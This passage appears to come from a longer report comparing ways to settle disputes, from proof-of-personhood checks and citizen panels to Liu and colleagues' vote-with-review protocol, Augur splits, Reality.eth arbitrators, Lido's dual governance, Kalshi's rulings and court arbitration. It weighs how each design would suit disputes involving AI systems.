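A proof-of-personhood credential shows only that an account belongs to a real person who doesn't have another one. Worldcoin uses biometric scans for this, and BrightID uses people's social connections. Proof of Humanity, which Kleros helps develop, requires a name, a photo, a short video and the support of somebody already on the register. Other people can challenge a false entry.

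If these checks work, they fix quadratic voting. Someone with 10,000 tokens and one identity gets only 100 votes, and would have to split the tokens evenly across 100 identities to get 1,000. A court could also ignore tokens and give each person one vote, so buying tokens would not add votes.

An attacker can still buy people's votes. Suppose 10,000 people have registered and 5 percent of them vote, all honestly. The attacker could outvote them by paying $50 each to 501 people who would not otherwise vote, at a total cost of $25,050. These people may own none of the court's tokens. If so, they would lose nothing when the token's price collapsed, and in that respect they would be cheaper to bribe than token holders. If the court paid voters for agreeing with the majority, the attacker could also offer a P + epsilon bribe.

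Bennett and colleagues conclude that proof of personhood works only if acquiring enough identities costs more than the attacker can gain. They also point out that stricter checks tend to intrude on privacy and exclude people who can't or won't enrol. Incentives to register can help a new system grow, but they may also attract dishonest people. Kleros (2026) announced in January that the first 10,000 people on Proof of Humanity's new register would get free tokens, which encourages people to join but also gives dishonest people a reason to register twice.

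### Citizen panels

Choosing a panel by lot from the general public makes it much harder to buy votes in advance. Mendoza chooses its criminal juries this way. For 2023, officials drew nine three-digit numbers, and voters whose identity numbers ended in one of them went on a preliminary list of 10,888 people, according to El Cuco Digital's *Si tu DNI termina en alguno de estos números podés ser jurado*. Nobody can improve their chances of being picked by opening more accounts or buying tokens, and a briber doesn't know whom to approach until after the draw.

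This makes it rather strange that the second stage of Mendoza's agreement with Kleros would train local people to serve as jurors through Kleros's token. Mendoza has an electoral roll, so it doesn't need tokens to tell people apart. It could draw jurors from the roll and still use Kleros's software to show them the evidence and collect their votes.

AI developers and governments have tried similar panels, mainly for setting rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative of the country, propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and later adopted one principle from the exercise, on the rights of people with disabilities, for Claude. The same year, Meta held a forum on AI chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.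 In early 2024, Belgium gathered 60 residents, chosen by lot, to discuss AI over three weekends.

None of these panels could make a binding decision. Anthropic and Meta decided what to do with the answers they received, and the Belgian panel advised politicians. The panels show that ordinary people can discuss AI policy in a structured way, but not how well a panel would withstand pressure from a company with $100 million at stake in its ruling. A panel's organisers also choose the question, the background material and the expert speakers, so a company that can't influence the draw may try to influence these choices instead.

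The other drawback is cost. Paying 60 people $100 a day for six days comes to $36,000, before travel, staff and experts. In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with public input on AI, a rough guide to the price of a small pilot. A panel would be far too expensive for a $200 dispute over a data file, but cheap for a decision on whether to release a powerful model. It could also settle a general question once, such as whether agents may submit forms on police websites, and leave individual cases to a cheaper decision-maker.

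### Barring interested voters

None of these voting rules excludes people who will profit from the result, whereas ordinary courts do. A US federal judge must step aside from any case in which they have a financial interest, however small, and lawyers can ask potential jurors about their connections to the parties. Many people with an interest would probably decide honestly, but neither the losing side nor the judges themselves can be sure that they did.

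UMA could adopt a similar rule for Polymarket disputes by having its software reject votes from any account that held shares in the disputed market. This would catch careless voters, but anyone else could bet from a new account or ask a friend to place the bet. The Wall Street Journal linked many UMA voters to their Polymarket accounts, but those voters had little reason to hide the connection. Under this rule, they would have a good reason to hide it, because they could lose their vote.

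Banning holders from voting on disputes they have bet on could make capture cheaper. Suppose holders have staked 20 million UMA tokens, and an answer needs 65 percent of the total, or 13 million, to pass. Holders with 8 million of those tokens have visible bets and are barred. If the software still counts their tokens in the total, the remaining 12 million are too few to pass any answer. If it leaves their tokens out, an attacker with a hidden bet needs only 7.8 million tokens instead of 13 million.

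Attackers could also use the rule against honest voters. Polymarket shares are tokens, which people can send to an account without its owner's consent. An attacker could send a few cents' worth of shares to every large voter they expected to oppose them. The software would have to ignore small holdings or give voters time to get rid of unwanted shares, and either exception would make the ban easier to evade.

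A better rule might require voters to declare that they have no interest in the result, and confiscate their stake if somebody proves otherwise. Part of the stake could go to whoever provided the proof. This would encourage a bettor's friends and business partners to report them, though somebody would have to judge the evidence. The threat of punishment works best against voters who are publicly identified and have careers to lose. A lawyer on an Argentine consumer panel could lose their licence for hiding a connection to the company, while an anonymous token holder risks only the tokens in one account.

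Disputes about AI also make it hard to decide which interests should disqualify a voter. A rule could reasonably exclude a developer's employees, investors and direct competitors. But many other people use the developer's models at work or own funds that hold its shares. If the court's token also funds the AI project in question, a strict rule would exclude every voter.

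## Appeals, vetoes and outside review

A court that can't keep out interested voters can still let someone else review their rulings. If token holders no longer have the last word, their votes are worth less to an attacker. But whoever does have it becomes the new target, and the extra step takes time and money. Some of these designs can undo a wrong ruling, while others only punish the people who made it.

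### Vote first, review later

In the protocol that Liu and colleagues propose, token holders still decide the dispute, but they can lose their stake afterwards if a trusted reviewer finds that they backed a false answer. It works like this:

1. Somebody proposes an answer and posts a bond. If nobody challenges the answer, it stands, as it would in UMA.
2. The software collects challenged markets into a batch. For each one, it estimates the most an attacker could gain from a false ruling, for instance from the open interest, and works out how much stake the vote needs.
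3. It announces a reward, and voters choose how much stake to commit to each market. A market that attracts too little stake has to wait.
4. The voters check the evidence and vote. Their answer is final, and traders get paid without further delay.
5. The stake behind the winning answer stays locked for a set period. During that time, anyone who thinks the answer was false can post a bond and send it to the reviewer.
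6. If the reviewer agrees, the voters who backed the false answer lose the stake they committed to it, along with their reward. The money can go to the people who lost out.

The review doesn't reverse the ruling. In the Ukraine minerals market, holders of "Yes" shares would have kept their winnings, and holders of "No" shares would have had to rely on compensation from the voters' stake. That stake might have been worth less by then if the scandal had lowered the token's price.

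Under the new protocol, a voter who commits $1 million to a false answer could lose all of it. UMA's slash is only 0.1 percent, and voters avoid it if the false answer wins.

### How much stake a vote needs

The protocol lets a vote go ahead only if voters have committed at least

required stake = possible gain / corruption threshold.

Suppose a market has $1 million of open interest and an answer needs 65 percent of the vote. The required stake is $1 million / 0.65, or about $1.54 million. An attacker must control 65 percent of that stake, or $1 million, and would lose it all to gain at most $1 million. With a 50 percent threshold, the required stake would be $2 million.

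Without a reviewer, the same market would need ten times as much stake if the attacker's only loss were a 10 percent fall in the token's price.

Checking each market separately isn't enough when the same stake backs several of them. Suppose voters have $1 million between them and commit all of it to each of two markets that require $600,000. Either vote would be safe by itself. But an attacker with $650,000 of the stake can win both, gain $390,000 from each, and lose the $650,000 only once, for a profit of $130,000.

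To prevent this, the protocol calculates a load for each voter in each market:

load = required stake × voter's share of the stake committed to that market.

A voter's loads can't add up to more than their available stake. The attacker's loads would be $390,000 in each market, or $780,000 in total, but the attacker has only $650,000 available, so one of the markets has to wait. Together, the two markets need $1.2 million of stake, and the voters have only $1 million.

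### What it would have cost on Polymarket

Liu and colleagues applied these rules to 3,029 Polymarket markets that people had challenged before June 2026. For each challenge, they treated the open interest at the time as the possible gain and compared the required stake with what UMA's voters then held.

In 24 markets, fewer than one in a hundred, the voters' entire stake was so small that an attacker could have gained more from a false ruling than the tokens needed to control the vote were worth. These markets have the most money in them relative to the stake, so an attacker would pick them. The problem has grown since 2025 because the dollar value of UMA's stake has fallen. A market with $5 million of open interest would require about $7.7 million of stake, and at some points the voters had less.

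For the other markets, the study estimated the reward needed to attract enough voters. Nobody records what it costs a voter to check the evidence, so the study used three assumed averages: 20 cents with help from an AI model, $1 for about five minutes of human work, and $4 for about twenty minutes. With the baseline of $1, 99 percent of the markets needed a reward of about $120 or less. That figure fell to about $20 at 20 cents and rose to about $480 at $4. One forfeited $750 bond would have covered any of these three amounts.

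The rewards are small because checking the evidence takes a voter the same work whether they commit $100 or $1 million. The cheapest way to reach the required stake is therefore to recruit one or a few very large holders. The protocol does nothing to spread power more widely, so a single holder could decide some markets alone, which is safe only as long as that holder fears the reviewer.

Large holders also seem unlikely to accept so little. A voter who commits $1.54 million and sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that the reviewer will wrongly take it has an expected loss of $1,540, more than ten times the baseline reward. The simulation leaves out this risk because it assumes the reviewer never makes mistakes. It also omits the compensation voters might want for locking their stake, which in the test would have been for 48 hours.

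### What the reviewer has to get right

Liu and colleagues prove that attacks on the vote are unprofitable, but their proof assumes that every dispute has a clear correct answer that voters can find, that somebody escalates every false ruling in time, and that the reviewer is honest and correct.

The assumption of a clear answer excludes many of the disputes people have fought over hardest. The paper lists the markets on Strategy's bitcoin sale and Zelensky's suit as ambiguous cases outside its model. Slashing voters for a "wrong" answer makes little sense if reasonable people can read the rule either way. The model fits the Ukraine ruling much better because the governments plainly hadn't reached a deal yet.

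Escalation protects people poorly when each loses only a little and few ask for a review. For example, the seller who delivered the same incomplete file to 1,000 buyers at $200 each could keep all the money at first. With a 50 percent threshold, each claim requires $400 of stake, so the seller can win every claim by committing $200 to each. If every buyer asks for a review, the seller gains $200,000 but loses the same amount. If only one in ten does, the seller loses $20,000 and comes out $180,000 ahead.

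The reviewer is the obvious person to bribe. A corrupt reviewer could protect an attacker's stake or confiscate an honest voter's. Voters who feared this would start to predict the reviewer's opinion instead of looking for the truth, much as UMA's voters now follow Polymarket's clarifications. Disputes over markets that need more stake than the voters own would go straight to the reviewer, so the largest disputes would depend on that one authority.

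Many disputes don't need an eminent arbitrator because it is too early to answer them, though having the reviewer decide everything would be simpler.

### Augur's split

Augur has no reviewer, and its last resort is to split its token into rival versions. *Augur* (2015), the system's white paper, argues that holders will choose the true version because nobody wants to trade on a market they expect to resolve falsely. Tokens in the false versions should then become worthless.

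The threat of a split may be enough to protect ordinary markets. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) models a system in which people who stake on the losing answer forfeit their tokens to those who staked on the winning one. If everyone expects a split to favour the truth, anyone who sees a false answer can profit by disputing it, and splits should rarely happen.

A holder with most of the tokens can still capture the result. After a split, other unresolved markets can move only to the winning version, according to *Reporters*, a guide to Augur's reporting system. So an attacker who moved 60 percent of the tokens to a false version would win the disputed market and take the other open markets along. Honest holders would keep the true version, but they would have to persuade traders to start again there. According to the white paper, nobody can dispute the outcome of a split, so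 the cheated traders would not get their money back.

Splitting the token is also slow. Holders have up to 60 days to choose, and disputes over all other markets stop in the meantime. When the developer Micah Zoltu planned to cause a split as a test, The Defiant reported that the dispute leading up to it would take 12 to 20 weeks, so the whole process would take about five to seven months. Zoltu wanted to reduce Augur's holders to "the set of people who are actually paying attention".

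The test, called the Moon Fork, began in 2026 with a market about NASA's Artemis II mission. Holders who miss the deadline are expected to end up with worthless tokens, according to The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets' Biggest Unanswered Question*, a syndicated article that promotes Augur's planned successor. That is harsh on holders who don't follow news about their tokens. Because supporters of the system arranged the split, it is a better test of whether holders take part than of whether they would resist a rich attacker.

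### An arbitrator named in advance

Reality.eth, another oracle, lets people answer a question by posting a bond and correct one another by posting larger ones. If they can't agree, one of them can pay an arbitrator for a final answer. Reality.eth's *Arbitrators* explains that the arbitrator can be any program on the blockchain, including one that relays the decision of a single expert, a committee or a court.

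The fee keeps small disputes away from the arbitrator. If the fee is $500 and the other side has posted a $400 bond, even someone who is certain to win has no financial reason to request arbitration. They would have one if the bond rose to $800.

If the arbitrator changes the answer, the money goes to whoever paid for the arbitration, even if another person had given the correct answer earlier. Without this rule, a liar could post the true answer with a small bond from one account and a false answer with a large bond from another, then get the money back through the first account after being caught.

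The Reality.eth project acknowledges that its system can't provide reliable answers if the arbitrator is untrustworthy, and its rules offer no appeal beyond what the arbitrator allows. Kleros juries can serve as the arbitrator. Their decisions can be appealed, but jurors are drawn by a stake-weighted lottery. A project can also have its own token holders arbitrate, which again raises the problem of capture by large holders. If a question has no arbitrator, the side that can put up the most tokens wins.

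The arbitrator may also have a financial interest in the answer. Telcoin, a cryptocurrency project, uses Reality.eth to carry out votes and has its own Compliance Council settle disputes about them. Under Telcoin's *Zodiac Reality Arbitrator Contract*, people who win a dispute get their fee back, while the council keeps the fees of those who lose. The council therefore earns money only when it rejects a complaint. A flat fee, payable whoever wins, would remove this bias.

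Naming the arbitrator in advance works well when two AI agents are making a deal, because either can refuse the deal over the choice of arbitrator. But a person harmed by someone else's agent had no chance to refuse.

### Delays and vetoes

A delay gives people time to notice a captured vote, and a veto lets them block its result. In the DAO attacks described earlier, a trusted insider usually held the veto. Lido gives its customers a weaker form of veto.

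Lido stakes its customers' ether to help run the Ethereum blockchain and gives them a token called stETH in return. Holders of a different token, LDO, control its DAO, so they could pass a change that harmed the customers. Under an arrangement called dual governance, a decision normally waits three days before the software can carry it out, according to Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance*. Customers who object can lock their stETH in protest:

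- If they lock 1 percent of all the ether staked through Lido, the delay rises to five days, and it grows as more people join, as The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* explains.
- If they lock 10 percent, the DAO can't carry out any decision until the objectors have withdrawn their ether or the DAO has dropped the proposal. Lido calls this a "rage quit".

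The growing delay matters because withdrawing staked ether can be slow when many people want to leave at once. *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, the original proposal, rejected an ordinary fixed delay for this reason. According to Lido's *Dual Governance*, a protest can last at most 45 days, after which the withdrawals begin.

The great strength of this protest is that buying more LDO doesn't help an attacker defeat it. Its weakness is the amount of money objectors need. For every $1 billion staked through Lido, it takes $10 million to extend the delay and $100 million to force a freeze, so small customers have to organise quickly or hope that a large one agrees with them. A rich objector could also abuse the process to delay useful changes, though not for free. Objectors who have already requested a withdrawal can add their claim to the protest, but Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance* warns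 that after a freeze those claims stay locked for another 60 to 180 days.

The freeze delays a bad decision but doesn't cancel it. LDO holders can drop the decision, and might if enough customers threatened to leave. Otherwise it takes effect once the objectors have left, and applies to the customers who stay.

People harmed by an AI system usually have no deposit to withdraw, so Lido's version would do little for them. A plain veto is more useful for decisions about a model. If a vote to release the weights took effect only after 30 days, and an independent body could cancel it before then, an attacker would have to win the vote and also capture that body. A corrupt body acting alone could at worst keep the model private, which a later decision could reverse. But a veto doesn't help when the danger comes from inaction, for example if an attacker defeats a proposal to withdraw a harmful model.

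### Rulings by the operator

Kalshi, the regulated American exchange, has no token vote for large holders to capture. Its staff apply each contract's rules to a source named in advance, and Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* says a decision can take from one hour to more than twelve. Traders can ask Kalshi to settle a market, but DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* notes that the request is only a suggestion. If the outcome is unclear, a committee of Kalshi's own board can make a binding decision.

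This is quick and cheap, and traders can't gain influence over it by buying tokens. But customers have to trust that the company has no interest in the answer. In early 2026, Kalshi offered a market on whether Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, would leave office before 1 March. He died on 28 February. Many holders of "Yes" shares expected $1 a share, but Kalshi cited an exception for deaths and paid them the last price before he died. If that price was 50 cents, a trader who had bought at 40 cents would have made 10 cents a share instead of 60.

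On 2 March, Kalshi told its regulator that it was adding an explicit rule on deaths to its rulebook, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*. The market's terms already contained an exception, but the new rule suggests that the old wording had left room for argument.

Traders sued within days. The *Risch v Kalshi complaint* (2026), filed on 5 March, alleges that Kalshi kept accepting bets and promoted the market on social media while reports of Khamenei's death spread. The *Golan v Kalshi complaint* (2026) alleges that an affiliate, Kalshi Trading, took part in the market. If the affiliate held "No" shares, it would have saved money when Kalshi paid less than $1 for "Yes". These allegations are untested, but they describe the same conflict of interest that a UMA voter with a bet has, except that the operator doesn't need anyone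 else's votes to decide the outcome.

An operator can correct its own mistakes by refunding customers, and a regulator or court can pressure it to do so. Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets* describes one of the suits against Kalshi as a $54 million class action.

A marketplace that settles disputes between two of its customers acts as a third party, much as Kalshi ordinarily does. But a developer that rules on its own model's behaviour is a party to the dispute, so the access that outside assessors have recently gained matters.

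### Arbitration under the courts

Ordinary arbitration can also work with payments on a blockchain. The law firm Clifford Chance (2023) describes contracts whose code refers a dispute to arbitration, pauses payment while the arbitrator decides, and lets the arbitrator reverse or complete the transaction. Unlike the reviewer in Liu and colleagues' protocol, such an arbitrator can undo a mistake, as long as the program still controls the money. However, an honest seller has to wait for payment.

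Like the evaluators that AI agents hire, arbitrators have a reason to favour a company that sends them many cases. A court in the United States can set aside an award if it was obtained by corruption or the arbitrator was clearly biased, but generally not just because the arbitrator got the facts wrong.

Courts also decide which disputes a company can send to arbitration. On 25 November 2026, a US judge ruled that the arbitration clause of Robinhood, a retail broker, did not cover customers' claims about its sports event contracts. Tupikova (2026), in *Robinhood Loses Bid to Arbitrate Sports Event Contract Suit*, notes that the judge has not yet decided whether the claims are right. AI companies likewise can't assume that a clause in their terms of service will keep every complaint out of court.

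A court can provide a remedy even after a token vote has ended. Nechepurenko treats an oracle's answer as final once nobody can change it through an ordinary challenge and the program that requested it can use it. The two traders in the Strategy case, whose lawsuit The Block reported, could win a payment from Polymarket even if UMA's answer stayed on the blockchain.

Cost is the main drawback. An arbitrator who charges $200 an hour would cost as much in one hour as the disputed data file is worth. AI models could take the easier cases, just as UMA leaves undisputed answers to software. Kota based a scheme for escalating difficult questions on UMA's arrangement. If a panel of AI models matched the results of Kota's three models on 1,000 disputes between agents, and settled only those where its members agreed with high confidence, it would settle nearly 500 and get about ten wrong. The losers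 in those ten cases would need a right to a human hearing, at a fee they could recover if they won.

### Matching the designs to AI disputes

Small commercial claims involve little money, and escrow can hold it, so speed and cost matter most. An arbitrator both sides accepted beforehand is probably enough, with an AI model deciding routine cases and a person hearing appeals. The operator should also look for many similar claims against the same seller, since buyers often won't know about one another.

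When someone accuses a model of misconduct, the developer usually holds the evidence. A court, or an arbitrator with a court's support, is the best of these options because a judge can order the developer to produce its records. Stake-weighted voting adds very little, even with a reviewer, unless the question is a simple one about what the model did.

Decisions about a model's rules often have no correct answer for a reviewer to check votes against, so the reviewer has no basis for punishing voters. A delay and an independent veto are most valuable when a decision would be hard to reverse, whoever makes it.

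| Design | Small commercial claims | Alleged misconduct by a model | Decisions about a model's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote with later review (Liu and colleagues) | Workable if buyers escalate false rulings | Only for simple facts, such as whether a model sent a message | Poor, because there is often no correct answer to check |
| Token split (Augur) | Far too slow | Poor, since most victims hold no tokens | Possible only if each side can run its own copy of the model |
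| Arbitrator named in advance (Reality.eth) | Good if both sides accept the arbitrator | Poor for people who never agreed to one | Useful for interpreting rules, less so for writing them |
| Delay with a veto (Lido and others) | Can hold a payment but not decide who gets it | Too late once the harm has happened | Good, especially before a release |
| Operator's ruling (Kalshi) | Good if the operator has no interest in the sale | Poor if the operator built the model | Quick, but leaves the developer in control |
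| Arbitration under the courts | Good if AI models handle routine cases | The best of these if the developer must hand over its records | Suitable when someone breaks an agreed rule |
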